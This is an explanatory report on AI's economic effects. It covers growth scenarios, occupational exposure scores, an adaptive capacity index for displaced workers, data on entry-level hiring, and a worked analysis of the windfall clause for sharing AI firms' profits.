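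In Restrepo's model, workers can keep their jobs without sharing in growth, because wages approach the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If the computers that could do a receptionist's job would produce $30,000 a year of value in other uses, receptionists would earn about that much, however rich the economy became. Labor's share of income goes to zero, as in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios. The result applies once computing power is abundant, a condition that Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also emphasize in *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter.

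*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that covers only the years to 2030. It was published through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, rather than through the Centre. The paper attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios, which differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The table shows results for the start of 2030. Every row except growth and labor's share is a comparison with an economy without AI.

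| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

In all three scenarios, labor's share falls while the average wage rises. But the average wage leaves out people without jobs, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario. Once unemployment is included, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to capital. Wages outside the cognitive occupations rise by about a third, because AI in this model doesn't affect manual work and some of that work becomes scarcer.

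The rise in average wages also depends on how quickly investors can add capital. When Korinek and colleagues made the supply of capital much less responsive to its return, the average wage fell below its path without AI, by 1.6 percent in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent in the extreme one. When investors could add any amount at an unchanged return, wages rose by 5.6 and 30.1 percent, respectively. The race between automation and capital thus affects wages well before machines can do every task.

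Partial adoption slows AI's effects considerably. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, but people use it for only 40 percent of the work in those tasks, so it does about 12 percent of all work.

Automated research also has very little effect in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because research budgets grow only in line with GDP, physical tasks continue to limit research, and extra effort takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the manual jobs that gain most in their scenarios.

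The model's division of workers is also coarse. Managers, salespeople, professionals and office staff are in a single cognitive group and earn the same wage, so the model can't show which of them would lose most or find it hardest to change jobs.

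## Measuring which workers are exposed to AI and which could adapt

Sam Manning, a senior research fellow at the Centre, studies AI's effects on workers occupation by occupation, in much finer detail than the growth models allow. Before joining, he did research at OpenAI and worked on a trial of guaranteed income in the United States, according to GovAI's *Sam Manning* page. At OpenAI he helped create one of the most widely used measures of AI exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or perform, whether or not it does so today.

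### How "GPTs are GPTs" scores a job

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) argued that generative pretrained transformers (GPTs), the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies (also GPTs) like the steam engine. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Daniel Rock, at the University of Pennsylvania.

They used O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. They gave each task one of three labels:

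- E0: the model would not save that much time.
- E1: the model could halve the time through a chatbot alone.
- E2: the model could do so only with extra software built around it.

If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, there are three possible scores:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplementary ones. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Then α is 20 percent, β is 40 percent and ζ is 60 percent. Most later research uses β, which gives E2 tasks half weight because they need extra software that takes further investment to build.

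A β of 40 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 40 percent of the job. If all ten tasks take equally long and AI exactly halves the time for the exposed ones, a chatbot alone saves 10 percent of the worker's time, and a chatbot with all the extra software saves 30 percent. The score also doesn't show whether the employer would use that time to produce more or to employ fewer people. Eloundou and colleagues didn't predict how soon anyone would adopt the technology.

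"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, as did jobs that involve programming and writing. Jobs that rely on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. No job that needs only a few months' preparation had more than half of its tasks exposed.

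The ratings are fairly rough. The human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, so they knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs. An early version of GPT-4 also rated every task. For 81 percent of tasks, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on whether a chatbot alone would be enough. Chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement, because each side judged a chatbot to be enough for only about 15 percent of tasks. Agreement was much closer when the ratings were averaged over whole occupations and included the extra software.

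Dividing jobs into tasks also causes mistakes. O\*NET uses the same activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who sends email confirmations. Barbers were rated fairly exposed because the scores didn't reflect how much each task matters to the job. Some jobs may require skills that no list of tasks includes.

Even so, the scores do predict who uses AI. Manning later cited an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's exposure and how much its workers had adopted AI. But the raters were thinking of the models of early 2023. AI agents can now complete long software projects, so raters today would probably give different labels to many tasks that once needed extra software or seemed out of reach. The studies from 2026 described below still use the 2023 scores, so they can rank occupations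 better than they can measure how much work AI could now do.

### From occupations to companies

Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, applied the scores to companies. They averaged the scores of each firm's occupations, weighted by how many people the firm employs in each. A firm with 60 programmers at 70 percent and 40 cleaners at 5 percent would score 44 percent.

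GovAI reports that language models alone expose an average of 17 percent of a company's tasks, and that partial integration into workers' software raises this to 47 percent. The partial integration figure counts tasks that need software at half weight, so those tasks must make up about 60 percent of the total, and full integration would expose about 77 percent. The differences between these levels of integration are larger than the typical differences between firms at the same level, so how thoroughly a company builds AI into its systems may affect its exposure more than what kind of company it is.

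Firms with more technology workers scored higher. But the method assumes that accountants do the same tasks at every firm, so it can't distinguish a company that has reorganized its accounts department around AI from one that hasn't.

### A trial with law students

Exposure scores rest on judgments about how much time AI would save, but a randomized trial can measure the savings. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a commercial tool that looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and OpenAI and Vincent's owner provided free access to the tools.

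The trial ran in October and early November 2024. The 127 students each did six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer gets, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the Michigan law school's magazine. Three groups of students went through these conditions in different orders, so each assignment was done in all three ways. This keeps a strong group or an easy assignment from making one tool look better than it is.

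Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and students reported how many minutes it took. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), defined productivity as the average grade divided by those minutes.

Productivity rose on five of the six assignments, by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and by 38 to 115 percent with Vincent, according to the 2025 working paper of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The 2026 journal version gives 50 to 130 percent for the two tools together. Quality improved on four assignments, by roughly 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). It did not improve on the contract, a non-disclosure agreement. Work done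 with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources. Work done with Vincent contained 3, about as many as students produced without AI.

The productivity gains look larger than the changes in time and quality behind them. The tools cut the average time by 12 to 37 percent. With o1-preview, the biggest quality gain and the biggest time saving were both 28 percent. Even if both had come on the same assignment, grade per minute would have risen by only 78 percent. This is probably because the researchers averaged each student's ratio of grade to time, which gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly. Suppose two students always get the same grade and take 50 and 150 minutes. If AI lets the faster one finish in 20 minutes and doesn't help the other, the average time falls by 15 percent, but the average grade per minute rises by 112 percent. The time savings are a better guide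 to how many lawyers a firm would need for the same work.

The trial's results also provide a check on the exposure scores. A task counts as exposed if AI can at least halve the time it takes, and neither tool halved the average time on any assignment. The students were new to the tools and may have used them less well than experienced lawyers would. Both tools are also now two years old, so today's models would probably do better. But if the 2023 raters thought tasks like these were exposed, the trial suggests they were describing what AI would soon be able to do with practice and better software.

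### The adaptive capacity index

A lawyer and a secretary may have similar exposure to AI but very different prospects if they lose their jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) paired the β scores with an index of adaptive capacity, which measures how well workers in an occupation could cope with losing their jobs. The January 9, 2026 version covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the US workforce. Tomás Aguirre was a research assistant at the Centre.

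The index has four components:

1. Savings. This is the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. People with savings can spend longer looking for a suitable job, although there is little evidence that they end up with better pay.
2. Transferable skills. Research that Manning and Aguirre cite found that workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable lost 1 to 4 percent less in earnings.
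3. Local density. Workers in crowded labor markets have more employers nearby.
4. Age. The index counts the share of workers aged 55 or over as a disadvantage. In one American study, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

The formula for transferable skills compares occupation *i* with every possible destination *j*:

*T*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *E*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 + *g*<sub>*j*</sub>)*s*<sub>*ij*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *E*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 + *g*<sub>*j*</sub>)

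*E*<sub>*j*</sub> is employment in the destination, *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is its official projected growth from 2024 to 2034, and *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how similar the two jobs' skills and activities are. An occupation scores well if it resembles large, growing ones.

Manning and Aguirre limited extreme values, then measured how many standard deviations each occupation is above or below the average on each component. They reversed the sign for age and averaged the four components with equal weights. For example, an occupation one standard deviation above average on savings, density and the share of older workers, and average on skills, gets (1 + 0 + 1 − 1)/4, or 0.25. They then ranked the results against the workforce, so a score of 75 means the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75 percent of US workers.

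They chose equal weights for simplicity, since they took no position on which component matters most. But equal weights don't give the components equal influence on the score. Workers' savings tend to be higher in occupations with more older workers, so those two components partly cancel out. The correlations in the paper imply that the averaged score correlates at about 0.67 with savings, 0.64 with transferable skills and 0.63 with density, but only 0.25 with having fewer older workers.

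Exposure and adaptive capacity are positively correlated (0.50). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce covered, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. The remaining 4.5 million fall in between.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
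| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

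Women make up about 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a companion article for Brookings. These workers' share of local employment is highest in state capitals and college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, where governments and universities employ many clerks. But the share ranges only from 2.4 to 6.9 percent across metropolitan areas, so aid aimed at a few towns would miss most of these workers.

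The headline result depends heavily on savings. Without them, the other three components would have a correlation of only about 0.30 with exposure, again calculated from the paper's figures. Many highly exposed workers rank well largely because they have savings, which help them get through a period without work but don't create a job for them to move to.

### Why another version gives 3.3 million

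In the version of their study for the NBER volume on transformative AI, Manning and Aguirre report that 3.3 million workers, or 2.5 percent, combine high exposure to AI with low capacity to adapt. This version covers 300 occupations and 91.9 percent of the workforce. An occupation needs enough data to enter the sample, including at least 15 respondents in a Census Bureau survey of wealth, so the occupations covered depend on the data and the inclusion rules.

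The smaller sample explains only part of the difference. The 300-occupation version has 34.7 million highly exposed workers, 2.4 million fewer than the other version, and 23.9 million of them have above-median capacity. Another 7.5 million fall between the bottom quarter and the median, compared with 4.5 million in the other version. Some large occupations are therefore probably in the bottom quarter in one version and in the next quarter up in the other.

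This could easily happen because either all of an occupation's workers are counted or none are. Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million, and general office clerks are 41 percent of the total. They score 22, three points below the cutoff. If they scored 26, the total would drop to 3.6 million, even though no clerk's circumstances would have changed. Medical secretaries and insurance sales agents are even closer to the cutoff. Both versions support the finding that clerical workers are the most vulnerable of the highly exposed, but their totals are not reliable counts of people who need help.

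### Where the index could mislead

The biggest assumption is that there will be other jobs. If AI halved employment in every occupation, the numerator and denominator of the skills formula would both halve, so every score would stay the same. The final ranking has the same limitation, since half the workforce will always be above the median, even in a depression.

The formula also doesn't account for whether AI threatens the jobs that workers would move to. A web designer scores higher for having skills that suit marketing, although marketing managers are highly exposed too. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index may work best when displacement is isolated, because most of the evidence behind it comes from local layoffs. If AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than workers' own characteristics. Manning and Aguirre give the example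 of displaced clerks moving into child care, which has little exposure to AI. If enough clerks did this, child care workers would become more vulnerable too.

These conditions hold in the faster growth scenarios, where labor's share of income falls because machines can replace people in most work. The index is much more useful for a slower transition in which some office jobs disappear while the rest of the economy keeps hiring.

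The index also scores occupations rather than individual workers. The Brookings article compares a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old network architect in a smaller market who has spent a whole career at one small firm. Both score 99. A government that used the index alone to decide who qualifies for help would turn away the second worker and might accept an office clerk with ample savings. It would do better to use the index to decide where to look for need, then check each person's savings and prospects.

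The index also does not cover harm to people who keep their jobs. Freund and Mann (2025) point out that AI may disrupt work by transforming jobs even if it displaces nobody. A translator who now corrects machine translations for a lower fee would be one example.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

So far, the clearest signs of trouble are among people trying to start a career. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations by the β scores and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

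Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

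The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment has been flat or rising where people use it mainly to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace the written-down knowledge that graduates bring than the knowledge people gain through experience.

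They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, with most of the discrepancy in education, health care and public administration. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

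SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other data and methods have reached a range of results. AI is plausibly reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

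The adaptive capacity index would not have identified these workers. Software development scores well on it because developers typically have good savings and transferable skills, but a 23-year-old applicant doesn't have the typical developer's savings. The baseline index lowers an occupation's score for having older workers but not for having inexperienced ones, though Manning and Aguirre tested versions that include the share of workers under 25. The index also measures how well people would cope with losing a job, which doesn't capture the situation of graduates who can't find one. Manning and Aguirre do cite research showing that people who graduate in a recession can earn less for years, so a slow start may reduce earnings even without a layoff.

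### Better data for the Department of Labor

Many of these disagreements persist because nobody can connect records of who uses AI with records of who gets hired, paid or dismissed. In March 2025, Manning sent the US government his own proposals for filling this gap in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025). He wanted the Census Bureau to keep asking businesses every two weeks about their use of AI, and AI companies to publish anonymous usage data. He also asked for closer monitoring of the most vulnerable occupations and for quarterly figures on moves between occupations, since the official data tracked only moves between industries. He proposed secure remote access to confidential data because approved researchers sometimes had to travel to a designated building to use it.

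That July the White House's AI Action Plan told the Department of Labor to create a research hub on AI and work. The Centre's researchers helped write advice for it, which the think tank where Manning is also a fellow published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025). It recommends four steps:

1. Get usage data from AI developers and link them to figures on jobs and pay.
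2. Get data on hiring and wages from payroll and recruitment companies.
3. Add questions about AI to the main federal surveys of households and businesses.
4. Ask a small group of independent economists to analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

The department has since announced 41 founding partners on its *AI Workforce Hub* page. They include six of the ten companies that the advice named as possible data sources (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, LinkedIn and Indeed), but not Anthropic, xAI, Revelio Labs or ADP. These absences matter because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP data to measure employment and Anthropic's usage data to distinguish automation from assistance, though the hub could still use what these companies publish. The federal statistical agencies are also taking part, according to CDO Magazine.

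The partners have promised to share data, but researchers outside the government may not have access to it. In August 2026, Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* still found a lack of detailed, timely, impartial and widely available data on how AI affects workers. Usage data are also limited, because a company can see that someone asked its model to write a contract but not whether a law firm then hired one fewer junior lawyer.

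Manning's proposal to track moves between occupations would help most with testing the adaptive capacity index. If displaced secretaries take longer to find work and lose more pay than displaced marketing managers with similar exposure, the index measures something useful. If both groups struggle equally because employers have stopped hiring for all kinds of office jobs, savings and transferable skills matter less than the index implies.

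## How the windfall clause would work

Savings and transferable skills can help displaced workers move to another job, but they won't be enough if labor's share of income falls as far as some growth models allow. Most income would then go to the owners of capital, and everyone else would need some claim on it. The Centre proposes creating that claim through a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to donate part of any extremely large future profits.

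The idea comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "common good principle" is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought this left room for ordinary commercial incentives. A company could keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and promise to share everything above it evenly among all people. The promise would cost almost nothing to make, because any given company would be extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling.

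Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues turned this into a draft mechanism, which the Centre published in January 2020. All six belonged to the Centre, then still at Oxford. OpenAI helped fund the work, and O'Keefe, the lead author, already gave an OpenAI contact address. The six wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause, all things considered, but thought it promising enough to investigate.

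### What a company would owe

O’Keefe and colleagues take a company's annual profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and divide them by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. They treat profits of at least 1 percent of GWP as a windfall. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of GWP | Share of that part it must donate |
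|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If *p* is the company's profit as a percentage of GWP, its donation *D*, also as a percentage of GWP, is

*D* = 0 if *p* ≤ 0.1

*D* = 0.01(*p* − 0.1) if 0.1 < *p* ≤ 1

*D* = 0.009 + 0.2(*p* − 1) if 1 < *p* ≤ 10

*D* = 1.809 + 0.5(*p* − 10) if *p* > 10

The report's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or 9.8 percent of its profits.

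A company with profits of 15 percent of GWP would owe 0.009 percent of GWP from the second bracket, 1.8 percent from the third and 2.5 percent from the fourth and highest. The total would be 4.309 percent of GWP, or 28.7 percent of its profits.

### Six criteria for the schedule

O'Keefe and colleagues did not think their percentages were the best possible. They wanted to show that a workable schedule exists, and judged it by six criteria:

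1. Transparency. Outsiders should be able to work out easily what a company owes and whether it has paid.
2. Scale-sensitivity. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks enormous today might look modest after decades of fast growth. A ceiling fixed in dollars, like the one in Bostrom's example, fails this test.
3. Adequacy. The donations should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause, such as unemployment and inequality.
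4. Pre-windfall commitment. Companies should pay small amounts before they reach a windfall. This gives everyone practice while little money is at stake, and makes it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant the promise to bind it.
5. Incentive alignment. A company should always keep more money if it earns more.
6. Competitiveness. Companies that sign should still be able to invest and to compete with those that don't.

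The brackets mainly serve the fifth criterion. Suppose GWP is $100 trillion, and a simpler clause makes companies donate 20 percent of all their profits once those profits exceed 1 percent of GWP. A company earning exactly $1 trillion keeps all of it. If it earns another $10 billion, it owes $202 billion and keeps only $808 billion, so it would do better to hide the extra profit or waste it on unnecessary equipment. It would have to earn $1.25 trillion to keep as much as it did at the threshold.

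Under the bracketed schedule, the higher rate applies only to the extra $10 billion. The company donates $11 billion, up from $9 billion, and keeps $8 billion more than before. The rate on each additional dollar still jumps from 1 to 20 percent, but the total donation rises gradually. Bostrom's version also avoids a jump in the total, but it takes every dollar above the ceiling, so a company that reaches the ceiling has no financial reason to earn more.

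It is harder to judge whether the payments would be large enough. The $488 billion in the example is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, but divided among 10 billion people it comes to about $49 each a year. Even the company earning 15 percent of GWP would provide only about $1,150 each in that economy. Such sums could matter a great deal to the world's poorest people, but they wouldn't replace a lost salary in a rich country and are far below the $40,000 a year that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn considered. The clause would help displaced workers much more if the money went to them rather than to everyone.

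Higher rates would raise more money but make it harder for signatories to compete. In the third bracket, a signatory would pay the 20 percent rate on top of the 21 percent US federal corporate tax. It would give up between 37 and 41 percent of each extra dollar of profit, depending on how much of the donation it could deduct from its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company with profits that large could afford this, since it would already be extremely competitive.

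They also suggested other designs. The obligation could depend on the company's stock market value, which is harder to understate without upsetting shareholders, but then a company might owe money in a year it made a loss. A company could instead give shares to a nonprofit. Or companies more likely to earn a windfall could promise less, because the same promise costs them more.

### What signing would cost

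Signing early costs a company little because the payments are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discounted future payments by 10 percent a year, roughly the return that investors in internet companies require, and got a present cost of $64.9 billion if the windfall happens. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives an expected cost of $649 million.

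This figure is somewhat too low because they multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay. The standard method for a 10 percent discount rate is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.08 billion because the yearly difference compounds over 41 years or more.

The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars. The report's estimate of the clause's cost is about 60 percent higher than that, and the corrected figure is about 2.6 times Gilead's donation. But Gilead gave that much in a single year, while the clause's cost covers all future years, so signing looks affordable for a large company on either estimate. The 1 percent chance matters much more than the choice between the two estimates, and the report uses it only as an optimistic illustration.

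### Why a company might sign

A company that signs the windfall clause gets the benefits of signing at once. One is general goodwill, which is worth most to well-known companies that sell directly to the public.

Signing the clause could also help a company recruit. Staff at Google and Microsoft had recently protested against military and immigration contracts, which suggested that many AI researchers cared what their employer did. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Nyborg and Zhang, who found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one. But companies earn such reputations in many ways, so the finding doesn't show how much a promise about improbable profits would help.

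The third benefit is lower political risk, probably the most important benefit if a windfall is likely. A company earning trillions while many people were out of work would face pressure for heavy taxes or nationalization. If it had already promised to share the windfall, people expecting to benefit might oppose such measures. The promise could be especially useful abroad, where a government that seized the company's assets would anger other countries waiting for their share. A company that expects to lose much of a windfall to taxes or seizure anyway gives up less by signing, and gets credit for volunteering.

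It is unclear whether companies find this persuasive. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that the Centre had pitched the idea informally in a few places, to generally positive reactions, but had not yet held formal discussions. The announcement of the report, *FHI Report*, promised further work with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits.

### The argument from American corporate law

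Directors of an American company must act in its best interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware law, since many of the largest American companies are incorporated there. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its courts usually accept directors' judgment that a gift benefits the company, even if the benefit is as vague as goodwill. O'Keefe said in a talk that courts had upheld the donation in all seven cases where shareholders had challenged one.

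The gift does have to be reasonable. Delaware judges have taken guidance from the tax code, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10 percent of taxable income. The $488 billion example, at 9.8 percent of profits, would fall just under that limit. Once profits passed about 1.9 percent of GWP, the schedule would require a company to give away more than 10 percent of them.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options from which he made more than $5.3 billion in 2012 and 2013. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier in 2005, so paying him that much then would have been absurd, but granting the options was reasonable because nobody knew they would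 be worth so much.

A shareholder who objected only when the windfall arrived would also probably be too late. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue, and the organization due to receive the money would have rights under the contract, which courts are reluctant to take away from an innocent party. Enforcing the promise against a company that had become one of the most powerful in the world would be a separate problem.

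The argument seems sound for a company with a very small chance of a windfall, though no court has considered a promise like this. It gets weaker as the chance grows, because the directors would be knowingly giving away a lot of money. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive. They also looked briefly at China, where company law requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities", but none of them was an expert in Chinese law and they treated that analysis as preliminary.

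### Who would receive the money

The clause needs a distributor, an organization that receives the donations and either spends them or passes them on. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the distributor to do as much good as possible with the money, be accountable for how it did so, seem legitimate to the people affected, and be acceptable to the companies. They sketched three designs without choosing one.

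The first, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the most cost-effective projects. Because a few people would control enormous sums, several managers would have to approve each grant. The managers would also live in different countries and could not fund projects that mainly benefited their own countries. The fund's charter could also give an outside party the right to sue managers who misused the money. In the United States, normally only a state's attorney general can bring such a suit, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

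The second, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. It could pay out cash or invest for later generations, and its beneficiaries could take the trustees to court. It might use its money to buy the company that funded it, which would return some of the windfall to that company's shareholders.

The third, the AI for Good Fund, would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger. One team might work on health and another on infrastructure, while an oversight body of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives moved money between them.

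The first two designs show how the aims conflict. Experts could direct money to malaria prevention, which GiveWell had found more cost-effective than handing out cash, but billions of people would have no say in the experts' choices. Equal payments are easier to defend as fair, but would send much of the money to people who hardly need it. The third design avoids some disputes by adopting goals that governments have already agreed on. It also gives AI companies a seat on the body that spends the money and a likely role in supplying the technology. This would make the design attractive to the companies but give everyone else reason to be suspicious of it.

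### Earlier promises to share

Parts of the clause have precedents. Newman's Own, a food company, gives all its profits to charity. Google announced before its 2004 stock market listing that it would devote about 1 percent of its equity and profits to its foundation. OpenAI had recently adopted a "capped-profit" structure, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Technology entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge make a binding promise to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Norway's government had saved over $1 trillion of the country's oil wealth for present and future citizens.

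Union Minière du Haut-Katanga mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the atomic bomb. Its profits were so large that it feared criticism and nationalization, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The case supports the report's point that political risk can make a company generous. It also shows the weakness of waiting until the profits have arrived, when both the company and the government may have reasons to keep quiet about them.

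None of these precedents combines a binding promise by a company, a threshold tied to the world economy, and beneficiaries around the world. The Founders Pledge is probably the closest in form, since founders sign before they know whether their companies will be worth anything.

### Alphabet and Nvidia pass the first threshold

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company that would have owed anything in 2018. It made about $111 billion, or 0.129 percent of a GWP of $85.8 trillion. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made $59.5 billion, about 0.07 percent. These figures appear to be profits after tax, although the schedule uses profits before tax.

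At least two technology companies have since passed the 0.1 percent line. World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so the line was $118.2 billion. Alphabet reported operating income of $129.0 billion and a profit after tax of $132.2 billion for that year, according to Verdict. Nvidia had operating income of $130.4 billion and a profit after tax of $120.1 billion in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies' profits were over the line after tax, so they were also over it before tax.

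Alphabet and Nvidia would owe very little under the schedule. Alphabet's pre-tax profit was at least $14 billion above the threshold for donating, so its donation would be at least $140 million. Nvidia's would be about $122 million if its pre-tax profit was close to its operating income. A windfall in the report's sense would have required $1.18 trillion, about nine times what either company made. The schedule counts profits from any source, including Alphabet's advertising business, so exceeding the threshold doesn't mean that AI has produced a windfall.

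The result also depends on how one measures the world economy. The IMF's figure uses market exchange rates, as did the 2018 comparison. Adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries, world output was $210.3 trillion, and neither company's reported profits reached 0.1 percent of that. A real contract would have to specify the measure, because the choice could determine whether a company owed anything.

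Nvidia is growing fast enough that its donation would soon be more than a token. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Four such quarters at the previous year's operating margin would produce an operating profit of about $232 billion, or 0.18 percent of the world output the IMF projects for 2026. The donation would then be about $1.1 billion.

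Nvidia's profit margin was about 60 percent, which makes very large profits somewhat easier to imagine than they were in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to picture any company earning more than 10 percent of GWP. They assumed a margin of 20 percent, which they considered unusually high. A company with that margin would need sales equal to half of GWP to earn that much. At Nvidia's margin, it would need sales of about 17 percent of GWP.

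Rising profits also make the promise more expensive to sign. If a board thought its company had a 10 percent chance of owing the report's $488 billion a year, starting ten years from now, the expected cost of signing would be about $207 billion at the same 10 percent discount rate. That is nearly 200 times the corrected cost in the original example. Directors would find it much harder to convince shareholders that signing was an inexpensive way to win goodwill.

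## Objections to the windfall clause and other ways to share AI income

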